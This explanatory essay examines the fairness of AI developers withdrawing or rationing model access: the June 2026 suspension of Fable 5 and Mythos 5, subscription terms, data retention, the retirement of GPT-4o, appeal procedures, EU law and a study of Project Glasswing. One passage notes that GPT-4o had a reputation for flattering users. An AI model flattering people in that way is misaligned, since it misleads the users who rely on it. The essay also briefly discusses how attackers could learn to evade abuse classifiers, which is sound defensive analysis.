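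The backup is not worth its cost if the chance of losing access is below 5%. Before June 2026, a startup could reasonably have put the risk of an export order below that threshold, since the US government had never been known to restrict a particular model in this way. After June 12, everyone knew it could happen. A startup that still had no backup in December would therefore have a weaker complaint than one that lost access in June.

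Kaplow's argument has to be adjusted when one party controls the risk. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* argues that the economic literature wrongly treats changes in law like changes in the facts. A rule change, unlike a drought, is a government's decision. A developer also controls its own decisions, and if users bear all the losses from them, it has less reason to avoid careless changes or misleading promises.

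Fixed payments can reduce this conflict. If the startup would get $20,000 after a withdrawal whatever design it had chosen, it would not get more by dropping the backup, and the developer would still have to pay for withdrawing access. The payment would have to be small enough that nobody signs up just to collect it.

The economist Steven Shavell offers a reason to protect some existing users. People who have already spent money to comply with one rule would have to spend again to comply with a new one, so rules should change less readily. Sometimes the best policy is grandfathering, which exempts people who complied with the old rule from the new one. A security team that bought managed devices to qualify for an access tier could use this argument against a slightly stricter device rule. The argument is much weaker if the old devices turn out to be easy to hack.

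### What is fair to people who never had access?

Protecting expectations favors people who already have access. An applicant who never got in has no access to lose, but may need the model more. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness applies the same standard to both. As Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have claims to a single good they cannot share, Broome recommends a weighted lottery.

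Suppose a developer can safely admit one more organization, and three apply with claims of strength 5, 3 and 2. Broome's lottery would give them chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Admitting the applicant with the strongest claim would leave the other two with no chance, even though they also have claims.

A claim in Broome's sense is a duty that someone owes to a particular person. Giving Mythos 5 to a brilliant researcher might do a lot of good, but that alone does not give the researcher a claim. A claim could come from urgent need, or from criteria that the developer has applied to others. A refused applicant that meets the criteria as well as an admitted organization has an equal claim. When the admitted organization joined makes no difference unless it has since relied on its access.

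Nobody can measure claims precisely enough to run such a lottery with confidence. But developers can often divide access, which reduces the need for one. They can give an organization fewer seats, a usage limit, or finished results without direct use of the model. A small water utility that doesn't get Mythos 5 itself might have a fair complaint if it can't get a scan of its software either.

Broome's theory oddly implies that the June suspension was fairer than the partial restoration that followed. When Anthropic cut everyone off, it satisfied all claims equally because it satisfied none of them. When it restored Mythos 5 to selected US organizations two weeks later, it treated foreign partners with similar claims worse, so fairness in Broome's sense declined even though more people had the model.

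*Fairness Between Competing Claims* objects to this feature of Broome's theory, arguing that fairness cannot depend only on how well one person does relative to another. *Treating Broome Fairly* replies that critics have often misunderstood what the theory implies, and starts from the principle that equal claims should get equal treatment. Broome can also accept that the June 26 return was the right decision, because fairness is only one of the things that matter. The foreign partners would still have a complaint, and the government would owe them a reason for the delay.

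### Six people affected in June 2026

The table applies these grounds to six typical people and organizations on the evening of June 12.

| Who | Main grounds | What weakens the claim | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team halfway through an audit with Mythos 5 | Invited reliance, need, protection of third parties | It had used this model for at most three days | Enough access to finish the urgent work |
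| Subscriber who upgraded to get Fable 5 | Contract, promise | The loss is small and other models still work | A refund or replacement days |
| Developer whose product used Fable 5 | Invited reliance | It could have kept a backup | A modest fixed credit and help with switching |
| Foreign-national employee | Equal treatment | Anthropic did not choose the rule | An assessment that does not rest on nationality alone |
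| Applicant that Anthropic had refused | Equal treatment, sometimes need | Nobody had promised it a place | The same criteria as for admitted organizations |
| Person who depends on unpatched software | Need, protection | The same models could help attackers | A decision that counts the harm of both misuse and delay |

Subscribers have the simplest claim. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to people who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 if they canceled by June 20. This would have been more generous than the usual policy, under which payments are non-refundable unless the terms expressly provide for a refund. But subscribers who kept their plan in the hope that Fable 5 would return would have received nothing.

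The developer with a Fable 5 product had little time to become dependent on the model, which had been on sale for three days, though some customers had tested it before the launch. Many products could also fall back to Opus 4.8, although they would work less well. A company that had promised customers results only Fable 5 could deliver would be in more trouble, but it would have made that promise at its own risk.

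The foreign-national employee's complaint is different because it concerns the reason for losing access as well as the loss itself. A Canadian engineer at an American hospital had done nothing to suggest a risk, and an American criminal would have passed the same nationality test. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the engineer's American colleagues could have kept using Fable 5 while the engineer could not. Greenberg Traurig advised customers as well as developers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, so employers might also have had to sort their own staff by nationality.

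Governments have long treated citizens and foreigners differently when sharing sensitive technology, because a foreign state may be able to pressure its own nationals. That risk could justify barring some people from the weights of a powerful model, but it is a poor reason to stop a hospital's engineer from using a public model to debug a billing system.

A refused applicant could barely test its claim in June. Anthropic was still planning a program through which cybersecurity organizations could apply "in a more systematic manner", so the applicant had no detailed public criteria for comparing itself with the organizations that already had access. Its complaint did not depend on the suspension and would have been just as strong on June 11.

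The security team had the strongest claim to continued access because Anthropic had selected it and encouraged it to use Mythos 5 for exactly this work. Stopping an audit halfway can also leave many suspected flaws that nobody has verified or repaired, and other people bear much of that risk. The team had used Mythos 5 only briefly, which somewhat weakens its claim to have relied on it. A team that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have gone back to it, since the order named only the two newer models.

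People who depend on unpatched software may have more at stake than anyone in the table, but they need the flaws repaired, not access of their own. That need is the best reason to let the security team finish. The same people would want the government to cut the team off if a criminal had taken over its account.

Safety therefore outweighs the team's claim to access when keeping the team connected would probably do more harm than the rest of its work would prevent. A stolen password or credible evidence of a dishonest employee would justify suspending the team at once. Based on the published facts, the Amazon report did not justify suspending it, because the report concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Ordinary Fable 5 users also had weaker claims, so pausing their access for a few days of testing was easier to justify.

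People who lose access may be owed something even when the suspension is justified. Anthropic apologized to its customers on June 12, and Brown holds that whoever is responsible for a disappointed expectation should also compensate people for it. For the security team, this could mean a credit for wasted work and help moving its findings to another model.

### The temporary inclusion of Fable 5 in subscriptions

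Anthropic told subscribers in writing at launch that the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost through June 22. On June 23 it would remove the model from those plans, and subscribers would need usage credits, which means paying extra for what they use. Anthropic said it would extend the period if capacity allowed, and that it aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions later.

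The announcement created a clear expectation of 14 days of access. It gave no one a right to use Fable 5 on June 23, and anyone who reorganized their work as though the offer were permanent took the risk Kaplow describes. The stated aim of restoring the model later depended on capacity, so it was much weaker than a promise.

The suspension ended the 14 days early. Under the July 1 terms, subscribers would have had the model for only about 11 days, and during the last seven they could use no more than half their weekly limit on it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* drew attention to the shortfall.

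Hours before the July 7 cutoff, Anthropic extended the offer to July 12, according to Free Press Journal, and it later extended it again to July 19. By then subscribers had had Fable 5 for about 23 days, which more than made up the number of days but not the unrestricted use. But each extension came too late to help people plan. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that many people were losing sleep trying to make the most of the model before it disappeared. He thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable for Anthropic to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions altogether.

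From July 20, Max and Team Premium subscribers kept Fable 5 in their plans, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers received a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for their usage. Android Authority reported that Anthropic attributed the changing schedule to unexpectedly high demand. But at launch Anthropic had predicted that demand would be very high and hard to forecast, so it could have planned a longer and simpler trial.

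Max subscribers also lost some of their usage on the same day, when a temporary increase in limits ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* describes this as a 33% cut. Someone with a weekly limit of 150 units could use 75 of them on Fable 5 before the change. After July 20, the limit was 100 units, and 50 of them could go to Fable 5.

The Pro subscriber has the better complaint of the two, but it is still modest. Anthropic had said it aimed to restore Fable 5 for subscription plans, and it did not distinguish between cheap and expensive ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers still pay separately for Fable models, apart from limited-time offers. The $100 credit would buy 2 million output tokens at Fable 5's launch price, which is plenty for occasional questions but may not last long in heavy programming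 work. Because the credit was a fixed sum, it at least did not reward people for becoming more dependent on the model. Anthropic was rationing computing capacity, so no safety reason could override this claim.

### Data retention for customers who had none

The 30-day storage rule for Mythos-class models, which began on June 9, affected businesses that had arranged zero data retention. Quartz (2026) described it as overriding some of those arrangements. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

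A customer could fairly call Anthropic's new condition on Fable 5 a broken promise only if the customer's contract or Anthropic's statements had extended zero retention to future models. Fable 5 was a new product, and nobody had built a business on it on launch day. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that eligible customers could keep using earlier models under their existing settings and agreements.

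But the choice was harder for some customers. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company would keep their documents, and it cannot give up that protection for them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses that add a company to the list of those trusted with their data have to notify all their customers and update contracts. The law firm's clients are third parties with their own claim, and they may not know which AI model their lawyer uses.

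Anthropic had a real safety reason for retaining data, since some attacks show up only across many requests. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records all access.

The safety reason supports monitoring over time, but it does not settle who should hold the records. After businesses objected, Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers hold the records and have their own staff review any warnings. This alternative weakens the case for the original rule, though Anthropic might not have been able to build it by June. A temporary rule with a review date would have suited that situation better.

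CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the interim exemption Anthropic announced in September for eligible customers as a response to pressure from businesses. The change gave back some of what customers had wanted in June but created a new deadline. For customers on Amazon's cloud, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* gives December 31, 2026, as the end of the arrangement, which covers only internal use. A bank that moved confidential work to Fable 5.1 on this basis can reasonably expect the replacement to work before the exemption ends.

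Broome's theory also raises a question about who gets an exemption. Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system and a quarter of the 100 largest US companies. A small medical practice may have equally sensitive records but have had no influence over the design. If Anthropic exempted a bank because its data is confidential, the practice would have an equal claim. If the reason was that the bank is a valuable customer, the exemption would be a normal business decision but a weak answer to the practice's complaint.

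### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also depend on a model in ways that have little to do with its capabilities. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

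On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. On a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people.

A more capable replacement does not make up for the loss of a companion. A programmer who loses Fable 5 can finish much of the same work with Opus 4.8, but someone who confided in GPT-4o every evening may not want a better model with a different manner. These users cannot keep a backup as Kaplow recommends, and they cannot insure against the loss.

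Attachment alone still gives GPT-4o's users a weaker claim to continued access than the security team has. OpenAI had invited some of their reliance by making the model pleasant to talk to, but it had not promised to run the model forever. Permanent access could also harm some of the people who wanted it most. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering its users, and families had sued OpenAI over suicides they said the model had contributed to.

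The users had a stronger claim in February than in August in one respect, because Altman had since promised them plenty of notice. OpenAI gave them 15 days. That is probably enough time to move saved prompts to another model, but it is a short time to prepare for losing what a person has come to treat as a relationship.

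## What notice, reasons and appeal should people get?

Someone who loses access to an AI capability should normally get notice beforehand, learn the reason in enough detail to dispute it, and be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. In an emergency, the developer can withdraw access first and provide the notice, reasons and appeal soon afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI promise some of these protections to ordinary customers, but fewer to the vetted members of their cyber programs.

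### Why procedure matters even when the decision is right

A developer that revokes 100 accounts for good reasons and five by mistake usually can't tell which five are the mistakes. To find them, it has to give all 105 users a chance to respond.

Notice also helps people who can't change the outcome. A security team that knows it will lose access to a model in two weeks can finish its audit and move its findings elsewhere. Reasons help applicants fix simple problems, such as by replacing an unreadable passport scan. Without a reason, an applicant may wonder whether the developer suspects a crime.

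Fair treatment also affects whether people accept a decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed more than 1,500 people in Chicago about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Their view of these authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. A company could exploit this by using a polite appeals process to make people accept bad decisions.

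### Four conditions for fair rationing

In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an account of fair rationing called accountability for reasonableness. They were writing about health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. Reasonable people disagree about who should come first when there isn't enough for everyone, so Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a process that could make a refusal acceptable to people who would have chosen differently.

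- Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to the shared aim, which for an insurer is meeting varied health needs with limited money.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker changes it if new evidence or arguments justify this.
- Enforcement: some form of regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

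The relevance condition is the hardest to apply to an AI company. Members of a health plan pay into a common pool, so they have some shared idea of which reasons count. A developer's customers have no common pool, and the developer also wants to make money. But if a developer says it restricts a model for safety, people can fairly judge its reasons by that aim, because the developer chose it. Weak account security is then a relevant reason to refuse an applicant, but a small budget is not.

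### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

These conditions don't determine how much procedure a particular decision needs. American courts approach that question with a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped paying disability benefits to George Eldridge after reviewing his medical condition. He could respond in writing beforehand and get a full hearing afterward, but he argued that the hearing should have come first. The Court weighed three factors:

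- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that people did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, that doctors' written reports settled most cases, and that a hearing for everyone would be expensive. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that after the payments stopped, the bank foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home, their furniture was repossessed, and they had to sleep in one bed. The majority had designed the procedure for typical cases, and such a procedure can be harsh on someone whose case is unusual.

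The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the same year that the test measures procedures mainly by their accuracy and neglects the dignity of the person affected. His objection is a good reason to use the test alongside Daniels and Sabin's conditions, under which people are owed an explanation even if it would not change the result.

The test comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not companies. The Constitution therefore doesn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from removing a customer without a hearing. It does bind the Commerce Department, but it would probably have given little protection to the customers who lost Fable 5 in June. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision harmed them only indirectly.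 Anthropic's customers were in a similar position. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies' decisions in court.

### What the cyber programs promise

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down for its Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. The program's page mentions no appeal. An early October version listed general grounds for refusal, such as work outside the program's defensive purpose, doubts about an applicant's identity, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The later version of the page leaves out these reasons, which are relevant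 in Daniels and Sabin's sense but too general for an applicant to learn what went wrong.

Anthropic also changed how it describes its power to take access back. In early October, it wrote that it could "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" but did not say on what grounds. The later wording ties this power to activity that violates its policies, although Anthropic can still use it at any time and "in our sole discretion".

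OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* gives the company a broader right to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including ending a customer's access without a refund. OpenAI can also demand more documents or add conditions. If someone misuses the customer's credentials, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply.

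The companies' general terms protect customers more. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement let OpenAI suspend a business customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the rules, or to deal with a security emergency. OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, keep an emergency suspension narrow, and restore access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would notify customers, who could then end the contract. The addendum is part of this agreement, but the broader power it gives OpenAI probably makes these promises much weaker for members of the cyber program.

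Anthropic's commercial terms offer comparable protection. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, and a customer in serious breach had 30 days to fix the breach. Anthropic could end the contract immediately if it reasonably believed that the law prohibited the service.

### Why reapplying is not the same as appealing

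An appeal is a review of whether the first decision was wrong, which applying again doesn't provide because a new application is judged on whether the person qualifies now. If the mistake was in the developer's checks, an applicant who sends the same documents again will probably fail again.

Around August 19, 2026, some OpenAI users lost access to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of the company's cyber program. Several wrote in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had received no warning, and one had used the access for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, and emailed them instructions for verifying again. Some of them failed verification three times and could then no longer start the process.

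OpenAI says on its help page that Support cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. On the same page, OpenAI apologizes for the episode and says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This suggests that the original approvals may have been the mistake, in which case some of the later rejections were correct. But users had no way of knowing whether theirs was, and people who were wrongly rejected got the same message as people who should never have had access.

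In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI told the applicant more bluntly that cyber verification did not support "retries or appeals". The applicant, a security researcher, reported having passed the identity check and already belonging to Anthropic's program. According to OpenAI's newer help page, applicants can try again in some cases.

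Ordinary users have a clearer way to appeal. When OpenAI deactivates an account, the owner can fill in an appeal form, according to a reply to Balakhonov's *Account Deactivated in Error*. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes a similar form for banned users and a way for organizations on hold to request a review. Banned users can also export their data, with some restrictions that depend on what they did.

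### How often are these decisions wrong?

The most useful public figures are for Anthropic's ordinary account bans. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That is about 11% of the bans that people appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3% of those appealed.

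The true error rate in 2026 was probably between 0.4% and 11%. Many banned accounts presumably belong to spammers who know why they were banned and never appeal, so 11% is likely too high for all banned accounts. Some people with a good case don't bother to appeal, so 0.4% is likely too low. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in Eldridge's case, where the reversal rates cited by the two sides ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which cases they counted, and it did not treat the statistics as decisive.

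The rise from 3% to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that its reviewers became better at spotting them. Either way, appeals corrected many errors with a manageable amount of work. If a review takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), 398,000 appeals would take 99,500 hours, which is about six months' work for 100 people, or about 2.4 hours per corrected mistake. Human review should be easier to justify in a cyber program, which has far fewer members than a public chatbot and where a mistaken removal usually does more harm to the member removed.

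### A same-day order and changes with a date

The Commerce Department's June 12 order took effect the evening it arrived, without a specific explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and tech industries, just as Anthropic was looking to open the technology to more businesses. In its reply, Anthropic called for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

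Commerce could have acted just as quickly and still met part of that standard. For example, the order could have expired after 72 hours unless officials renewed it with written reasons. They would then have had to find out early whether other models could do the same things.

Anthropic announced the December 15 deadline for stricter login rules in its lowest cyber tier at least two months ahead. It also recommended a replacement for API keys and set a milder rule until then. Organizations that had joined the program or Project Glasswing earlier could keep using their existing models under their old terms.

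OpenAI has also set dates in advance. It first gave individual members of its cyber program until September 1 to register a physical security key, then moved the deadline to October 1. It has told customers that GPT-5.5-Cyber will leave its API on February 1, 2027, and that they should move to another model before then.

Advance notice adds little risk for changes like these because the danger is usually not immediate. There is still some risk, because a thief who has stolen a member's password has more time to use it while that member can log in without a physical key.

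### What European law adds

American law leaves most of these questions to the contract. Three sets of European Union rules go further, but only one clearly covers a hosted model.

| Law | Main protections | Does it cover a hosted model? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019) | 15 days' notice of new terms, reasons for a suspension, 30 days' notice before termination, an internal complaints process | Generally not | Yes as of June 2026, but the EU may repeal it |
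| Digital Services Act (2022) | Reasons for restrictions based on a user's content, and a complaints process on online platforms | Some features of chatbots, but probably not ordinary API access | Yes |
| Digital Content Directive (2019) | Advance notice of changes that make a service significantly worse, and a right to cancel | Yes, for consumers only | Yes |

The Platform-to-Business Regulation protects businesses that reach consumers through someone else's platform, such as a hotel on a booking site. A bank that buys access to a model wouldn't qualify, because it is the developer's customer and doesn't sell anything through the developer, but a shop that sells to consumers inside a chatbot might. Even where the regulation applies, its notice periods have exceptions, for instance when the law requires a platform to act at once.

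The EU may repeal the regulation. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal among the measures in a plan to simplify EU digital law. The repeal was still in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text of June 17. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) shows that Parliament's committees had only reached a draft report by late June. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that repeal is complicated because the EU's competition rules for large platforms borrow definitions from this regulation.

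The Digital Services Act is becoming more important for chatbots. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The classification is based on the number of people who use ChatGPT's search function, which Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports as 159.1 million a month.

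This may do little for someone who loses access. Services that store information for their users must give reasons, and those that also spread it to the public must also handle complaints. Being a search engine doesn't by itself put ChatGPT in either group. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to answer many open questions over the following months. Anthropic reports that the act covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

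The Digital Content Directive is the most useful of the three for an ordinary subscriber. A company may make a digital service worse only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. If the harm is more than minor, the company must warn the consumer reasonably far in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel for free within 30 days. The directive does not protect a penetration tester who uses the model for work, though it may protect an unpaid software maintainer. The Digital Omnibus proposal leaves the directive in place.

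OpenAI's consumer terms also differ by region. In the EU, OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that an account must close. In the matching clause for the rest of the world, it writes only "if we determine" (both clauses archived by ConductAtlas, 2026).

### Emergency suspension of a leaked account

Suppose someone in an unfamiliar country starts using an API key that belongs to a hospital's security team and asks the model for attacks on a power company. The developer puts the chance that the key was stolen at 80%. The numbers in this case and the next are invented.

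The hospital's interest is limited, because a day without the model costs it $5,000 and the developer can restore access afterward. There is a 20% chance that suspending access is a mistake, but one phone call could probably settle the question. If a thief has the key, each day the developer waits to suspend access causes $100,000 of harm on average.

If the developer waits a day for the hospital to answer, the expected harm is $80,000, which is the 80% chance of theft times $100,000. If it suspends the key at once, the hospital loses $5,000. The developer should therefore suspend the key before the hospital answers, even if the chance of theft were only a little above 5%.

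On the same figures, each further day of suspension costs the hospital another $5,000, so the review should be quick. Once the hospital has replaced the key, continuing the suspension usually has no benefit. The developer should not send the warning only to the account's email address, where a thief might read it first. It can ask each member to register a separate emergency contact on joining.

### A planned cut to a whole tier

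Suppose a developer wants to stop the 2,000 organizations in one tier from using its model to develop exploits, because new tests show that this capability is more dangerous than the developer thought. Some of these organizations have promised clients work that depends on it.

Nobody has accused these organizations of anything, so a mistake would lie in the developer's estimate of the danger or in its failure to foresee unusual cases. Publishing a draft rule and inviting comments would be a better way to find such mistakes than holding two thousand separate hearings. A testing firm might point out, for example, that older public models can already do the same work. American courts also distinguish general rules from decisions about individuals. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a property owner had no right to be heard before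 officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%.

Delay also does less harm here than with a stolen key. Suppose a sudden cut would cost each of 2,000 organizations $3,000, or $6 million in total, and 60 days' notice would let them avoid it. If leaving the capability open causes $20,000 of expected harm a day, the notice would prevent $6 million of losses at the risk of $1.2 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worth giving. It would stop being worthwhile if the expected harm rose above $100,000 a day.

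However, an announcement could lead a dishonest member to produce as many exploits as possible before the deadline. The developer can reduce this risk by monitoring more closely during the notice period and removing the most dangerous functions first.

| | Leaked account | Planned cut to a tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call to the emergency contact as the suspension begins | A public announcement 60 days ahead |
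| Reasons | Which key, when, and what someone used it for | The new evidence in outline, and why a narrower change would not be enough |
| Transition | Other keys and ordinary models keep working | No new members for the affected capability, and extra time for audits already under way |
| Review | A person looks at the case the same day, and a colleague handles any appeal within a week | Comments before the final decision, individual requests for exceptions, and a fixed date for reconsidering the cut |

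### Do detailed reasons help attackers?

A developer that explains exactly how it caught someone may teach that person how to avoid detection. The risk is greater if an attacker opens dozens of accounts, tries something slightly different with each, and compares the explanations.

But most reasons reveal nothing useful to an attacker. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports that OpenAI told them in July that it had removed their cyber access only because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. No attacker could exploit that explanation, and the user learned from it what to fix. The user then bought an eligible plan but still could not get through verification, and Support could not help.

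In sensitive cases, the developer can tell users what conduct led to the suspension without revealing which words or patterns set off its classifier. For example, it could write, "Someone used your key to scan a system outside your authorized list on May 3." That gives an honest team something to check and answer. A dishonest user already knows about the scan and learns mainly that the developer noticed it, which the suspension would have suggested anyway.

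A developer that withdraws a capability because of a new jailbreak should not publish the method while it still works. The developer can give a general reason at first and share the details after fixing the problem, as software companies commonly do with vulnerabilities.

Courts have dealt with much more dangerous secrets. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned terrorism suspects who lived under strict controls because of evidence they could not see. Special lawyers could read the secret evidence and argue for them, but Britain's highest court held that the government still had to tell the suspects enough about the allegations to instruct those lawyers effectively. An AI developer could follow the same approach on a smaller scale by giving the user an outline of the case and letting a reviewer who took no part in the original decision read the full file.

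## Has restricted access made people safer?

Early access to Mythos Preview helped large software companies find and publish many more flaws in their own products. Nobody has yet shown that attackers did less damage as a result, or that withholding the model from everyone else helped.

Anthropic argues that Project Glasswing helps defenders by giving them the better search tool first. Defenders and attackers search the same software for the same flaws, so defenders who get the tool first can repair flaws before attackers find them. Attackers who later get a similar tool will then have fewer flaws to find. Anthropic calls this an "asymmetric advantage".

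The argument has two parts, and each needs its own comparison. To measure the benefit of giving defenders access, a researcher would compare a world where only selected defenders have the model with one where nobody does. To measure the benefit of denying access to others, the researcher would compare that first world with one where everybody has the model. The benefit of denying access could be small or even negative when the benefit of giving it is large, because a restriction keeps out not only criminals but also honest people who would have used the model for defense.

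### How Mosk studied Project Glasswing

The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk analyzed all 176,384 vulnerabilities added to the CVE list between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. The records show whose product each flaw affects and when the flaw became public, and Mosk could also identify who found about three quarters of the flaws. Two other catalogs show which flaws attackers later exploited.

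Thirteen firms count as having access: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May 2026. Mosk compared them with three groups.

| Comparison group | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo | Anthropic bars them from all its models, so none could join later | Most are much smaller, and Chinese law restricts what they disclose |
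| The same firms plus nine Russian ones | Anthropic bars the Russian firms too | The Russian firms add only 10 vulnerabilities |
| 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel | They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely | Some may have got access in June, so the comparison stops in May |

Comparing totals would be misleading, because Microsoft publishes more flaws than a Chinese router maker with or without AI. Mosk therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. The main equation is:

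log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of a firm's vulnerabilities that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed for all of them at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures how much faster the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew in proportional terms.

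β measures the effect of access only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but two checks support it. The groups did not drift apart in the months before the partners got the model, and when Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the method found no effect.

### More flaws published, with no slowdown in repairs

In data from October 2025 to September 2026, Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms (β = 0.784). Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published 29 vulnerabilities a month, and access added about 36 a month. Including the Russian firms barely changed the estimate.

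The increase included serious flaws. High-impact vulnerabilities, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier number. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash.

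The firms were probably doing more than publishing a backlog of old reports. A company reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and the median wait from then until publication fell from 75 days to 22. Before access, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterward it published 32. These internal finds make up about a third of the increase in published flaws.

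The effect was much smaller, at about 40%, and less certain when measured against the 26 large firms from other countries. But that comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also still modest. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference.

Mosk also tested whether the extra discoveries slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records when it sends each report and when the vendor ships a fix. Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as fast as before, usually within a day.

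### Where outside researchers went

Outside researchers, who search a company's code for pay or credit, find many of its flaws. They had no access to Mythos Preview, but the Glasswing firms' security teams did, and the researchers now had to compete with those teams to find flaws in the firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had each found at least one flaw published in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers with no such focus. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and they were no more likely to stop working. The loss per person was small. A researcher who had mostly studied Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years.

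If these researchers moved because the easy flaws had already been found, companies that never had Mythos Preview still got some of its benefit. However, the researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already gradually declining in 2025, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. Mosk also counted credited flaws, not income, so some researchers may be earning less for the same work.

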